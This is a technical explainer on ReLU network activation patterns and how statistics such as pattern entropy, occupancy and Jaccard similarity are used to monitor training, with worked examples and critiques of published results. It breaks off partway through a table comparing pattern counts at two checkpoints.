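# Monitoring deep networks with activation-pattern statistics: entropy, similarity and activation regions during training

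## What an activation pattern is

A deep neural network consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. In one common kind of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the list of these on/off states is the input's activation pattern. Theorists first used activation patterns to study how complicated a function a network can compute. More recently, researchers have used them to monitor training by recording the patterns that a set of inputs produces and computing a few statistics, such as how many different patterns occur, how evenly the inputs spread over them, and how much they change between one stage of training and the next. People who train networks ordinarily monitor the outputs, using the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and the accuracy on examples held back from training. Pattern statistics describe the network's internal state.

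### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, $z$. The unit then applies an activation function to $z$ and passes the result on. The relevant activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns anything else into zero. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2025) describes these two cases as ReLU acting as the identity or deactivating the unit. The last layer usually has no ReLU and only forms weighted sums.

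At each training step, an algorithm runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, and changes each weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

A unit is on for an input if its pre-activation is above zero, and off otherwise. The activation pattern lists these states for every unit in a layer or in the whole network. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern across the network. Some authors write the states as plus and minus one and leave out inputs exactly on a boundary, which rarely makes a practical difference.

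### A network with three units

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden layer of three ReLU units with pre-activations $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The units' outputs are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the network's output is $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$.

The first unit switches between off and on along the vertical axis, the second along the horizontal axis, and the third along the slanted line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the standard argument for counting the regions into which such lines divide the plane. With no lines there is one region. A new line that crosses each of the $m$ existing lines at a different point has $m + 1$ segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. The three lines therefore raise the count from 1 to 2, then 4, then 7.

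Three on/off units allow $2^3 = 8$ patterns, but 001, with only the third unit on, never occurs. If the first two units are off, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is positive, so $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at most $-1$ and the third unit is also off.

| Pattern | Where it occurs | Output | Output if the third output weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| 100 | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
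| 101 | $x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $2 - x_1 - 2x_2$ | $x_1$ |
| 010 | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 > 0$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| 011 | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $2 - 2x_1 - x_2$ | $x_2$ |
| 110 | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| 111 | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $2 - x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| 001 | nowhere | none | none |

At the input (0.5, 0.2), the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, so the pattern is 110 and the output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. At (1, 1), all three pre-activations equal 1, so the pattern is 111 and the output is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

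This network computes the exclusive-or function (XOR) on the four corners of the unit square. It outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The corners have the patterns 000, 111, 100 and 010. The other three patterns occur at other points in the plane.

### Why the network is affine inside a region

Every output in the table is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This holds for ReLU networks of any depth.

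For a fixed activation pattern, ReLU multiplies each pre-activation by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. This operation is linear, so each layer computes an affine function of its input. A composition of affine functions is affine, so the whole network is also an affine function of its input as long as the pattern does not change.

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, write this out for a network with $L$ hidden layers. Let $W_0, \dots, W_L$ be the weight matrices and $b_0, \dots, b_L$ the biases, and for each hidden layer $l$ let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. These matrices are called masks. Multiplying a weight matrix by its mask gives a masked weight matrix $M_l = W_l D_l$, which is $W_l$ with the column of every switched-off unit set to zero. On every input $x$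 with that pattern the output is then $Kx + c$, with

$$K = M_L M_{L-1} \cdots M_1 W_0$$

$$c = b_L + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} M_L \cdots M_{k+1} \, b_k .$$

In the three-unit example, $W_0$ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), $b_0$ is (0, 0, −1), $W_1$ is (1, 1, −2), and $b_1$ is 0. For the pattern 110, the mask removes the third row, which leaves $K = (1, 1)$ and $c = 0$. For 111, the mask keeps every row, so $K = (1 - 2,\ 1 - 2) = (-1, -1)$ and $c = (-2)(-1) = 2$. Both results agree with the table.

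The matrix $K$ is also the network's Jacobian in that region, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out, so it gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 at (0.5, 0.2) and lowers it by 0.01 at (1, 1). The formula also gives a map for masks that no input can produce, such as $2 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$ for 001.

The same reasoning determines the shape of an activation region. With the pattern held constant, each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, "above zero" or "not above zero", and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this region is a convex polyhedron for networks of any depth. Because the region is convex, if two inputs share a pattern, every input on the line segment between them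 shares it too.

A unit in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line, or along a flat hyperplane when the input has more than two dimensions. A unit in a later layer receives inputs whose formulas change from region to region, so its boundary can bend wherever it meets a boundary from an earlier layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes an example network with two hidden layers of three units each. One of its second-layer units has the pre-activation $y - \max(0, x)$ for an input $(x, y)$. That unit switches along the horizontal axis to the left of the vertical axis, and along the diagonal $y = x$ to the right, where a first-layer unit is on.

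### When activation regions merge

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues give essentially this definition in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). In the three-unit network, the linear regions coincide with the activation regions, because the seven activation regions carry seven different affine functions.

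If the third output weight is set to zero, the output is just $h_1 + h_2$. The third unit still switches on and off along its slanted line, so the seven patterns still occur in the same places. But the patterns 100 and 101 now give the same function, $x_1$, on adjacent regions, which merge into one linear region. The same happens to 010 and 011, and to 110 and 111. The seven activation regions therefore form four linear regions, one for each quadrant of the plane.

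Units can also cancel each other's changes in slope. Two units with pre-activations $x$ and $-x$ and output weights 1 and −1 compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$. The slope therefore stays at 1 when the activation pattern changes at $x = 0$.

Merged regions need not be convex. In a two-layer example from Stargalla and colleagues, seven of the $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns occur. Two of them occur only along rays of the horizontal axis, so only five regions have area. Three of those five carry the same function, $-y$, and together they form a wedge covering 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin, which is not convex. The network therefore has seven, five or three regions, depending on whether one counts all patterns that occur, only those whose regions have area, or regions merged by function. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and trace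 several small errors in earlier papers to mixing them up.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that there are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and that for generic weights the two numbers are very similar. Exact coincidences of the kind above require special weights or a whole layer that is off. However, a pattern count does not measure how much the function differs between regions. If the third output weight in the example were −0.001 instead of zero, the network would have seven linear regions again, but three pairs of them would have almost the same function.

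### From counting regions to monitoring training

Interest in activation patterns began with the question of why a deep network should have more expressive power than a shallow one with the same number of units. Pascanu and colleagues proposed comparing the two by the largest number of linear regions each could produce, since each region adds a flat piece for approximating a curved function. Montúfar and colleagues sharpened the result and explained it by folding. A layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, so any function that later layers compute on that quadrant is repeated in all four. Repeated folding makes the maximum number of regions grow exponentially with depth. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the activation pattern as a string of the states of all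 units, and showed that a network with $n$ hidden layers of width $k$ and $m$ inputs has at most on the order of $k^{mn}$ patterns, whatever its weights.

These results concern the best possible weights, and Hanin and Rolnick showed that typical networks stay far below the maximum. Pascanu and colleagues had themselves warned that the pieces of a deep network share parameters, so their slopes cannot be set independently. Counting the regions of a particular network is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do it exactly, even with a single hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The total also gives little information about the data. A first layer of 256 units that takes images of 784 pixels as input can in general produce all $2^{256}$ patterns, but 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 of them.

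Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training*, therefore recorded the patterns that the training images produced in each layer at successive points in training, rather than counting patterns across the whole input space. On the four XOR corners, their approach would find four patterns in the example network instead of seven.

One reason to monitor a network with such counts is the hope that patterns show which affine map the network applies to each input. Hartmann and colleagues describe a ReLU layer as a selector that picks an affine map for each input, so the number of patterns in use gives a rough idea of how far the layer is from being linear. If all inputs shared one pattern, a single affine map could replace the layer without changing its output on those inputs.

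A pattern identifies a map only in combination with the weights. If a training step doubles all three output weights in the example, every output doubles but no pattern changes. If a step instead moves the third unit's bias from −1 to −0.6, that unit's pre-activation at (0.5, 0.2) rises from −0.3 to 0.1 and the pattern flips from 110 to 111. A smaller move, to −0.9, would not have changed the pattern at that input. Pérez-Corral and colleagues prove that for almost all weights and almost all inputs, a small enough change of the weights leaves the pattern unchanged. Patterns therefore record how training changes the network's division of its inputs, but not how it refines the maps within that division.

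Patterns can also be too specific to be useful. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, note that a trained network may give nearly every input its own pattern. They find the exact regions impractical for explaining a network's predictions through a handful of local linear models, so they train a smaller network with one hidden layer to imitate the original and then group similar patterns into a few clusters.

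Activation patterns may also be practical for monitoring, because reading one takes a single pass of the input through the network and no label (a record of the correct answer). One can therefore compute pattern statistics on unlabeled data, including the inputs a network receives after training. But a pattern alone doesn't show whether the output is correct. At (1, 1), the example network has the pattern 111 and the output 0, which is right if the task is exclusive-or and wrong if it is ordinary "or".

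## Recording patterns and measuring their entropy

To record activation patterns, one runs a fixed set of inputs through a network, notes which units are on for each input, and counts how often each pattern occurs. The entropy and other statistics are then simple to calculate from the counts. The earlier choices are harder, because the number of inputs, the width of the layer and the treatment of convolutions can each change the entropy measured for the same network.

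### Choosing the inputs, the layers and the moments

Probe inputs are the inputs used to record patterns. They should stay the same throughout training. Otherwise, a change in the counts between two checkpoints could come from the inputs instead of the network.

Hartmann and colleagues recorded patterns on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, mostly used test images, on which the network had not trained. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) also uses held-out examples. In a check on two small datasets, using all the examples instead changed its main statistic by at most 0.031 bits at the deepest layer. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU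 Transition Graphs*, recorded patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 points covering a square. A grid shows how a network with two inputs divides the plane, but not where real data would fall in it.

A pattern can cover one layer or several. Hartmann and colleagues treat each layer separately, while *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* joins the states of all layers up to a given depth into one pattern. Adding a layer to a joined pattern can split a group of inputs that share a pattern but never merge two groups. The number of patterns and their entropy therefore rise or stay level with depth, whatever the network has learned. Patterns from separate layers don't have this built-in trend, so the two kinds of depth profile aren't comparable.

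In residual networks, where shortcuts add a layer's input to its output, researchers must also choose which ReLU to read. Janik and Witaszczyk read the one after the addition because later layers receive its output.

How often to record depends mainly on how much computation it takes. With batches of 128 images, the size Janik and Witaszczyk used, running all 50,000 training images through the network after a step processes about 390 times as many images as the step itself. Hartmann and colleagues recorded after every training step for the first 3,000 steps. Janik and Witaszczyk measured after each of the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then every five or ten epochs. In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) used 20 evenly spaced checkpoints.

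### Freezing the network and reading the states

The weights have to stay constant during a recording. If training continued, the counts would mix patterns from different versions of the network. Hartmann and colleagues therefore freeze the network after each step and run the probe inputs through it before training continues.

For each input, the recording code compares every pre-activation with zero and stores each unit's state as 1 (on) or 0 (off). It can instead use the ReLU's output, which is positive exactly when the unit is on.

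In a network with batch normalisation, the same input and weights can give different patterns in training and evaluation modes. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's sum to produce the pre-activation that the ReLU receives, using the mean and spread of that unit's values. During training, these come from the current batch, but afterwards the network ordinarily uses averages stored during training. The shift affects which sums end up above zero. For example, if a unit's sum is 0.4 and normalisation only subtracts the mean and rescales, the unit is on in a batch with a mean of 0.3 and off in a batch with a mean of 0.5.

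Hartmann and colleagues chose training mode to reproduce the states that arise during training. An image's pattern then depends on the other images in its batch, so the batches should also stay the same from one recording to the next. For a finished network that receives new inputs, the stored averages are the better choice because the network will use them. In common software, a pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so the recording code has to restore them afterwards to avoid altering the network.

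### Why each position of a convolution counts

A convolutional layer applies the same set of units, called filters, at every position of an image or of the previous layer's output. A layer with 16 filters and an output of 32 by 32 positions produces 16 on/off values at each of 1,024 positions. Janik and Witaszczyk regard the set of filters as the elementary computing unit and the data as a long series of small patches fed to it, so they treat each position as a separate observation with a 16-bit pattern. Hartmann and colleagues count the same way. For $n$ images and an output of $w$ by $h$ positions, this gives $n \cdot w \cdot h$ observations, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give 51.2 million in this layer.

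One could instead record a single pattern per image, with $16 \times 1{,}024 = 16{,}384$ states. Almost every image would then have its own pattern, so counting patterns would be pointless. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* leaves convolutional and residual networks to future work, remarking that nearly every input to these networks has its own region.

Counting by position avoids that problem, but each pattern then describes the layer's response to a patch, so two images that produce the same patch patterns in a different arrangement contribute identical counts. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so the 51.2 million observations carry less information than 51.2 million independent ones would.

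### Counting patterns in a hash table

The simplest way to count patterns is to keep an array with one counter for each possible pattern. At four bytes per counter, the array takes $2^{16} \times 4$ bytes (262 kilobytes) for 16 units, $2^{32} \times 4$ bytes (about 17 gigabytes) for 32 units, and about 74 billion gigabytes for 64 units.

Hartmann and colleagues give different figures, about 2 gigabytes for 16 filters and 137 terabytes for 32. Multiplying the number of patterns by 32 bits gives 2.1 million and 137 billion bits, so their figures appear to be bit counts labelled as bytes, with unit prefixes one step too large. Their conclusion still holds, because a 17-gigabyte array for a single layer would exceed the 11.6 gigabytes of graphics memory they had, and some layers of their networks have 64 filters.

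A hash table needs room only for patterns that occur. A hash function turns each pattern into a slot number in a fixed-size table, and the slot holds that pattern's count. When the pattern occurs again, the function gives the same slot number, and the count goes up by one.

Recording patterns is easy for fully connected layers. The states of 256 units fit into 32 bytes, so the patterns of 60,000 images take less than 2 megabytes and can be stored in an ordinary dictionary in main memory. The procedure in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* hashes each input's joined pattern and treats inputs with the same hash as lying in the same region. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Computing the estimates for all 230 of the paper's small networks took 39 minutes on a workstation without a graphics processor.

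Convolutional layers are harder, because they can produce millions of patterns at every step. Copying these to main memory would slow training considerably, so Hartmann and colleagues keep a hash table for each layer on the graphics processor and balance the table sizes so that no table is more than 15 percent full. In one of their networks, with 32 filters in every convolutional layer, the first block of layers had up to 22 million distinct patterns before training. A table that is 15 percent full with 22 million patterns has about 147 million slots, which take up about 1.2 gigabytes for one layer if each slot holds a four-byte pattern and a four-byte count.

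The limit matters because two patterns can land in the same slot. If a table added their counts together, it would miss about 8 percent of the distinct patterns when it was 15 percent full, and half of them when it was 80 percent full. A table can avoid this by storing each pattern next to its count and trying another slot when the stored pattern differs, but the searches get longer as the table fills. Hartmann and colleagues use the fill level to judge whether their other measurements are valid. They call it occupancy, but more recent work uses that word for the share of distinct patterns among the observations.

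### From counts to entropy

Let $c_i$ be the number of observations with pattern $i$, $M$ the total number of observations, $K$ the number of distinct patterns observed, and $d$ the number of units. For a fully connected layer, $M$ is the number of probe inputs.

Suppose eight probe inputs pass through the three-unit example network. Four have the pattern 110, two have 111, one has 100 and one has 010, so the counts are (4, 2, 1, 1).

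| Statistic | Definition | Value for (4, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-pattern count | $K$ | 4 |
| Largest frequency | $\max_i c_i / M$ | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Pattern entropy | $H = -\sum_i \frac{c_i}{M} \log_2 \frac{c_i}{M}$ | 1.75 bits |
| Relative pattern entropy | $H / \min(d, \log_2 M)$ | 1.75/3 = 0.58 |
| Occupancy | $K / M$ | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Singleton fraction | patterns that occur once, divided by $K$ | 2/4 = 0.5 |

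The sum in the entropy formula runs over the patterns that occur. The most frequent pattern contributes $0.5 \times 1$, the next $0.25 \times 2$, and the two rare ones $0.125 \times 3$ each, for a total of 1.75. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an input's pattern if one asks about the most frequent patterns first. It also equals the entropy of $2^{1.75} \approx 3.4$ equally frequent patterns.

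The number of distinct patterns doesn't measure how evenly the inputs are spread across them. Counts of (5, 1, 1, 1) give four patterns but an entropy of only 1.55 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even split. The largest frequency is the share of inputs with the most common pattern, but it doesn't show how the other inputs are distributed.

Raw entropies aren't comparable between layers of different widths, so Hartmann and colleagues divide by the largest possible value. A layer with $d$ units can produce at most $2^d$ patterns, and $M$ observations can contain at most $M$, so the entropy can't exceed the smaller of $d$ and $\log_2 M$ bits. In the example, both are 3 bits. This limit isn't adjusted for patterns that the weights rule out. Only seven patterns can occur in the example network, so its entropy never exceeds $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits and its relative entropy never reaches 1.

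Either a layer's width or the number of observations can limit its entropy, and the limit that applies can change within a single network. The residual networks that these researchers trained on CIFAR-10 have 16 filters at 32 by 32 positions in the first block, 32 filters at 16 by 16 positions in the second, and 64 filters at 8 by 8 positions in the third. For 50,000 images, the width limits the maximum entropy to 16 bits in the first block, while the number of observations limits it to 23.6 bits in the second and 21.6 bits in the third. A relative entropy near 1 therefore means that a layer in the first block uses its 65,536 possible patterns almost evenly, but that nearly every observation in a later block has a different pattern.

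The entropy formula printed in Hartmann and colleagues' paper divides each count by $2^d$, the number of possible patterns, instead of by the total count $M$. The fractions then don't add up to 1 unless $M = 2^d$, as in the example. If the same counts came from a layer with four units, the printed formula would give 1.375 bits instead of 1.75. For 51.2 million observations spread evenly over 65,536 possible patterns, it would give about 5,000 bits instead of 16. Their upper limit of $\log_2 M$ makes sense only if the counts are divided by $M$, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in their computation.

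### Whole patterns and single units

One approach is to measure the entropy of each unit separately and add up the results. A unit that is on for a share $p$ of the observations has entropy $-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$. This is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, and 0 if it is always on or always off. The sum takes little computation and needs no hash table, but it ignores dependence between units.

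In the example, the first two units are each on for seven of the eight inputs and the third is on for two. Their entropies are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81 bits, which add up to 1.90, slightly more than the 1.75-bit entropy of the whole patterns. The gap is much wider if 64 units always switch together and are on half the time. The sum is then 64 bits, but the layer has only two patterns and an entropy of 1 bit.

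Janik and Witaszczyk start from the entropy of a single unit but define the complexity of a layer as the entropy of its whole pattern. They call the difference between the sum and the whole-pattern entropy the total correlation, and divide it by the sum to get a number between 0 and 1. (For entire networks they do add up the layers' entropies, which ignores dependence between layers.)

The number of possible patterns is far too large for counting to give reliable frequencies, but the entropy can be estimated another way. The probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of each unit's state given the states of the units before it. For each unit, a classifier is trained to predict the unit's state from those earlier states. The classifiers' average losses on held-out data add up to an estimate of the entropy. This estimate can exceed $\log_2 M$, the highest entropy that counting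 $M$ recorded patterns can give, but it depends on the quality of the classifiers. With unlimited data it is an upper bound, and it is too high wherever a classifier misses a dependence between units.

They trained the same 56-layer residual network on image datasets of varying difficulty. In the last block, the units were on about half the time on average for every dataset, but the entropy of the whole pattern was higher for the harder datasets. The average alone is not very informative, since it would be the same if half the units were always on and the other half always off. The normalised total correlation was lower for the harder datasets, so the units switched more independently of one another, a change that a sum of single-unit entropies would have missed.

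The sum is sometimes nearly right. Janik and Witaszczyk applied the same measures to recordings of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and found a normalised total correlation of about 0.02 in the primary visual area, so the sum would be only about 2 percent too high there.

Mostafa and Mondal sum the entropies of single units over all fully connected hidden layers, but they compute each entropy from the size of the unit's output rather than from whether the unit is on or off. They discard the cases in which a unit is off, sort its positive outputs into equal-sized bins, and compute the entropy of the histogram. This measures how widely a unit's output varies when it is on. It does not measure how often the unit switches or which units switch together.

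Over 20 checkpoints, this sum had a strong negative correlation with training accuracy, from −0.87 to −0.95 on four image datasets. I'd be cautious about reading much into these numbers, because any quantity that drifts steadily during training correlates with steadily rising accuracy. On two datasets with randomised labels the correlations were positive, 0.22 and 0.57, but those networks ended at training accuracies of only 12 and 11 percent, so they had learned very little. The result also doesn't carry over to pattern entropy, which rose during training in the residual networks of Janik and Witaszczyk.

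### When every input has its own pattern

If 10,000 probe inputs produce 10,000 different patterns, each pattern occurs once and the pattern entropy is $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, whether the network is trained or random. In this state, called saturation, the entropy depends only on the number of probe inputs.

A saturated sample still shows that repeated patterns are rare. Ten thousand inputs form about 50 million pairs. If the inputs are a random sample and no pair shares a pattern, the probability that two random inputs share one is very likely below one in a million. In that case, the entropy over the whole input distribution is at least about 20 bits. The entropy calculated from the sample would be 13.3 bits whether the true value was 20, 40 or 200 bits.

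Saturation begins in networks much smaller than those used in practice. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* includes measurements of networks with three hidden layers that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image is first reduced to a few numbers by keeping only the directions in which the images vary most. The table gives the occupancy for 10,000 test images, with each pattern covering all three layers.

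| Units per layer | 2 input dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.049 | 0.518 | 0.743 | 0.783 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.317 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With 10 input dimensions and 50 units per layer, nearly every image already has its own pattern. The original images have 784 pixels, and layers with hundreds of units are common.

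Single layers of convolutional networks do only somewhat better. Hartmann and colleagues derived their 32-filter network from a residual network. If it keeps that network's image resolutions, then before training, the 22 million patterns in its first block correspond to an occupancy of about 0.43, and the roughly 2 million in its last block to about 0.62.

Two samples with the same occupancy can differ in how much of their entropy comes from the sample size. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 5,000 distinct patterns. If every pattern occurs twice, the entropy is 12.3 bits. If 4,999 patterns occur once and one occurs 5,001 times, the entropy is 7.1 bits. The occupancy is 0.5 in both cases, but the singleton fraction is 0 in the first and almost 1 in the second.

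For this reason, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* recommends reporting both numbers with every estimate. It also gives the share of inputs that are alone in their region, which I find easier to interpret. Each such input adds $(\log_2 M)/M$ to the entropy, so if their share is $s$, the entropy is at least $s \log_2 M$. In a breast-tumour classifier with five layers of 25 units, 93 percent of the 114 held-out cases were alone in their region. Its pattern entropy is therefore at least 93 percent of the 6.8-bit maximum for 114 cases, whatever the network has learned.

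More probe inputs help only if the partition isn't too fine. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, increasing the number of points from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the largest network's occupancy from 0.411 to 0.163. For the tumour network, using all 569 cases instead of 114 lowered occupancy only from 0.961 to 0.893.

### Statistical corrections don't undo saturation

Entropies computed from observed frequencies tend to be too low, because a sample misses rare patterns. The Miller–Madow correction, one of several, adds $(K-1)/(2M \ln 2)$ bits for $K$ distinct patterns observed over $M$ inputs. For 10,000 inputs with 10,000 patterns, this adds 0.72 bits and raises the entropy from 13.3 to 14.0 bits. When every input has a different pattern, as in this example, the corrected value still depends only on the number of inputs.

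*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports a larger test of such corrections, applied to routing information rather than pattern entropy. Routing information measures, in bits, how much an input's region reveals about its label. It equals the entropy of the regions plus the entropy of the labels minus their joint entropy. If every input has its own region, the first and last terms are both $\log_2 M$ and cancel, so the routing information equals the label entropy, its maximum. The bias here is upward, so a correction should lower the estimate.

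The test covers 138 combinations of dataset, architecture, input dimension and layer. The table gives the average number of bits by which each correction lowered the estimate.

| Occupancy | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 (41 cases) | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Above 0.3 (56 cases) | 3.739 | 0.067 | 0.139 | 0.185 |
| Above 0.9 (19 cases) | 5.403 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.065 |

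At low occupancy, all four corrections are smaller than the 0.148-bit variation between training runs from different random starts, so the uncorrected estimate is usable.

The Miller–Madow correction fails badly at high occupancy. For routing information it subtracts $(K-1)(C-1)/(2M \ln 2)$ bits, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a region for every input, it subtracts about 6.5 bits from an estimate that equals the label entropy, about 3.3 bits. The result is about −3.2 bits, but mutual information can't be negative.

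The other three corrections are more misleading because their results look reasonable. Above an occupancy of 0.9, they change the estimate very little, because they adjust the entropy of the regions and the joint entropy of regions and labels by almost the same amount, and the adjustments cancel. The corrected values stay within 0.07 bits of the label entropy on average. Since the label entropy is the estimate's upper limit, the small correction is not evidence of a small bias.

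Repeating the training doesn't reveal saturation either. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.148 bits at occupancies below 0.05 to 0.002 bits at occupancies above 0.9. Narrow error bars on a pattern statistic can therefore result from saturation, so occupancy is worth checking first.

Another remedy is to make the partition coarser. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* proposes merging regions in which the same units of the last recorded layer are on and the network applies nearly the same linear map. This works only where such regions exist. With at least 10 input dimensions and a fairly loose tolerance, merging brought the estimate 0.27 to 0.43 bits below its upper limit, the label entropy, for networks with 15 units per layer. The drop was less than 0.08 bits for 25 units per layer. For 50 units, the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the limit because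 nearly every region had its own linear map.

### A plateau that matches the size of the grid

Saturation may also explain a published result about network width. Dhayalkar studies the ReLU transition graph, which has a node for every activation region and an edge between any two regions whose patterns differ in one unit. In one experiment, he measures region entropy, which is the pattern entropy of the whole network, in two-input networks of increasing width. The probe inputs are the 10,000 points of the 100-by-100 grid.

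The entropy rose from 1.316 at width 4, with 8 regions, to 9.210 at width 1,024, with 9,998 regions, and it levelled off beyond width 512. Dhayalkar interprets the plateau to mean that wider networks keep forming regions, but outside the part of the input space that the data occupy. He suggests that the plateau is a natural point to stop widening a network.

But the highest entropy that a grid of 10,000 points allows is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or 9.210 nats (13.3 bits). At width 1,024, the points fall into 9,998 regions, so nearly every point has a region to itself and the entropy has to equal that maximum to three decimals. The explanation about unoccupied space also doesn't fit this experiment very well, since the grid covers the whole square evenly.

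A rough count supports the simpler explanation. By the line-counting argument for a single layer, 1,024 lines in general position divide the plane into 524,801 regions, and 512 lines divide it into 131,329. Some of these regions lie outside the square, but the counts are 52 and 13 times the number of grid points, and further layers can only divide the plane more finely. The grid would therefore have far fewer points than the network has regions.

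I think the plateau is most likely the grid's ceiling, though the reported numbers don't prove it. Repeating the experiment with a different grid would settle this. On a grid of 50 by 50 points the entropy can't exceed 7.82, so if the grid causes the plateau, the entropy should level off at that value, and at a smaller width. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points the limit is 13.82, and the entropy at width 1,024 should then rise well above 9.21.

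## Comparing patterns between inputs and between checkpoints

Pattern entropy describes how evenly a set of inputs spreads over patterns at one checkpoint. It doesn't show which inputs have similar patterns, or whether the same patterns still occur at the next checkpoint. The right measure for these questions depends on whether one compares two inputs in the same network, the pattern counts of two checkpoints, or the patterns of the same inputs at two checkpoints.

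### Two inputs in the same network

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units whose states differ. For patterns $a$ and $b$ over $d$ units, with states 0 and 1, it is

$$d_H(a, b) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i - b_i| .$$

Dividing by $d$ gives the share of units that differ, which makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

In the three-unit example network, the inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (1, 1) have the patterns 110 and 111, so their distance is 1. With a single hidden layer, the distance equals the number of unit boundaries that the straight line between the inputs crosses, because each unit can switch only once along that line. In deeper networks the boundaries bend, so a unit can switch on and off again along the line, and the distance can be smaller than the number of crossings.

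Hamming distances still vary under saturation, since some pairs of patterns may differ in three units and others in three hundred. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on these distances.

However, a large distance doesn't imply a large difference in output. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the patterns 000 and 111, which are as far apart as possible, but the network outputs 0 at both. The patterns at (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ in only one unit, but the outputs are 0 and 1. Even two inputs in the same region, whose distance is 0, can have very different outputs because the region's affine map can be steep.

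### The pattern counts of two checkpoints

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. Applied to the sets $X$ and $Y$ of patterns that occur at two checkpoints, it ignores how often each pattern occurs. Weighted Jaccard similarity uses the counts $c_i$ and $c'_i$ of each pattern $i$:

$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}, \qquad J_W(c, c') = \frac{\sum_i \min(c_i, c'_i)}{\sum_i \max(c_i, c'_i)} .$$

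Suppose eight probe inputs produce the following counts at two checkpoints.

| | Pattern A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Second checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Smaller count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Larger count | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

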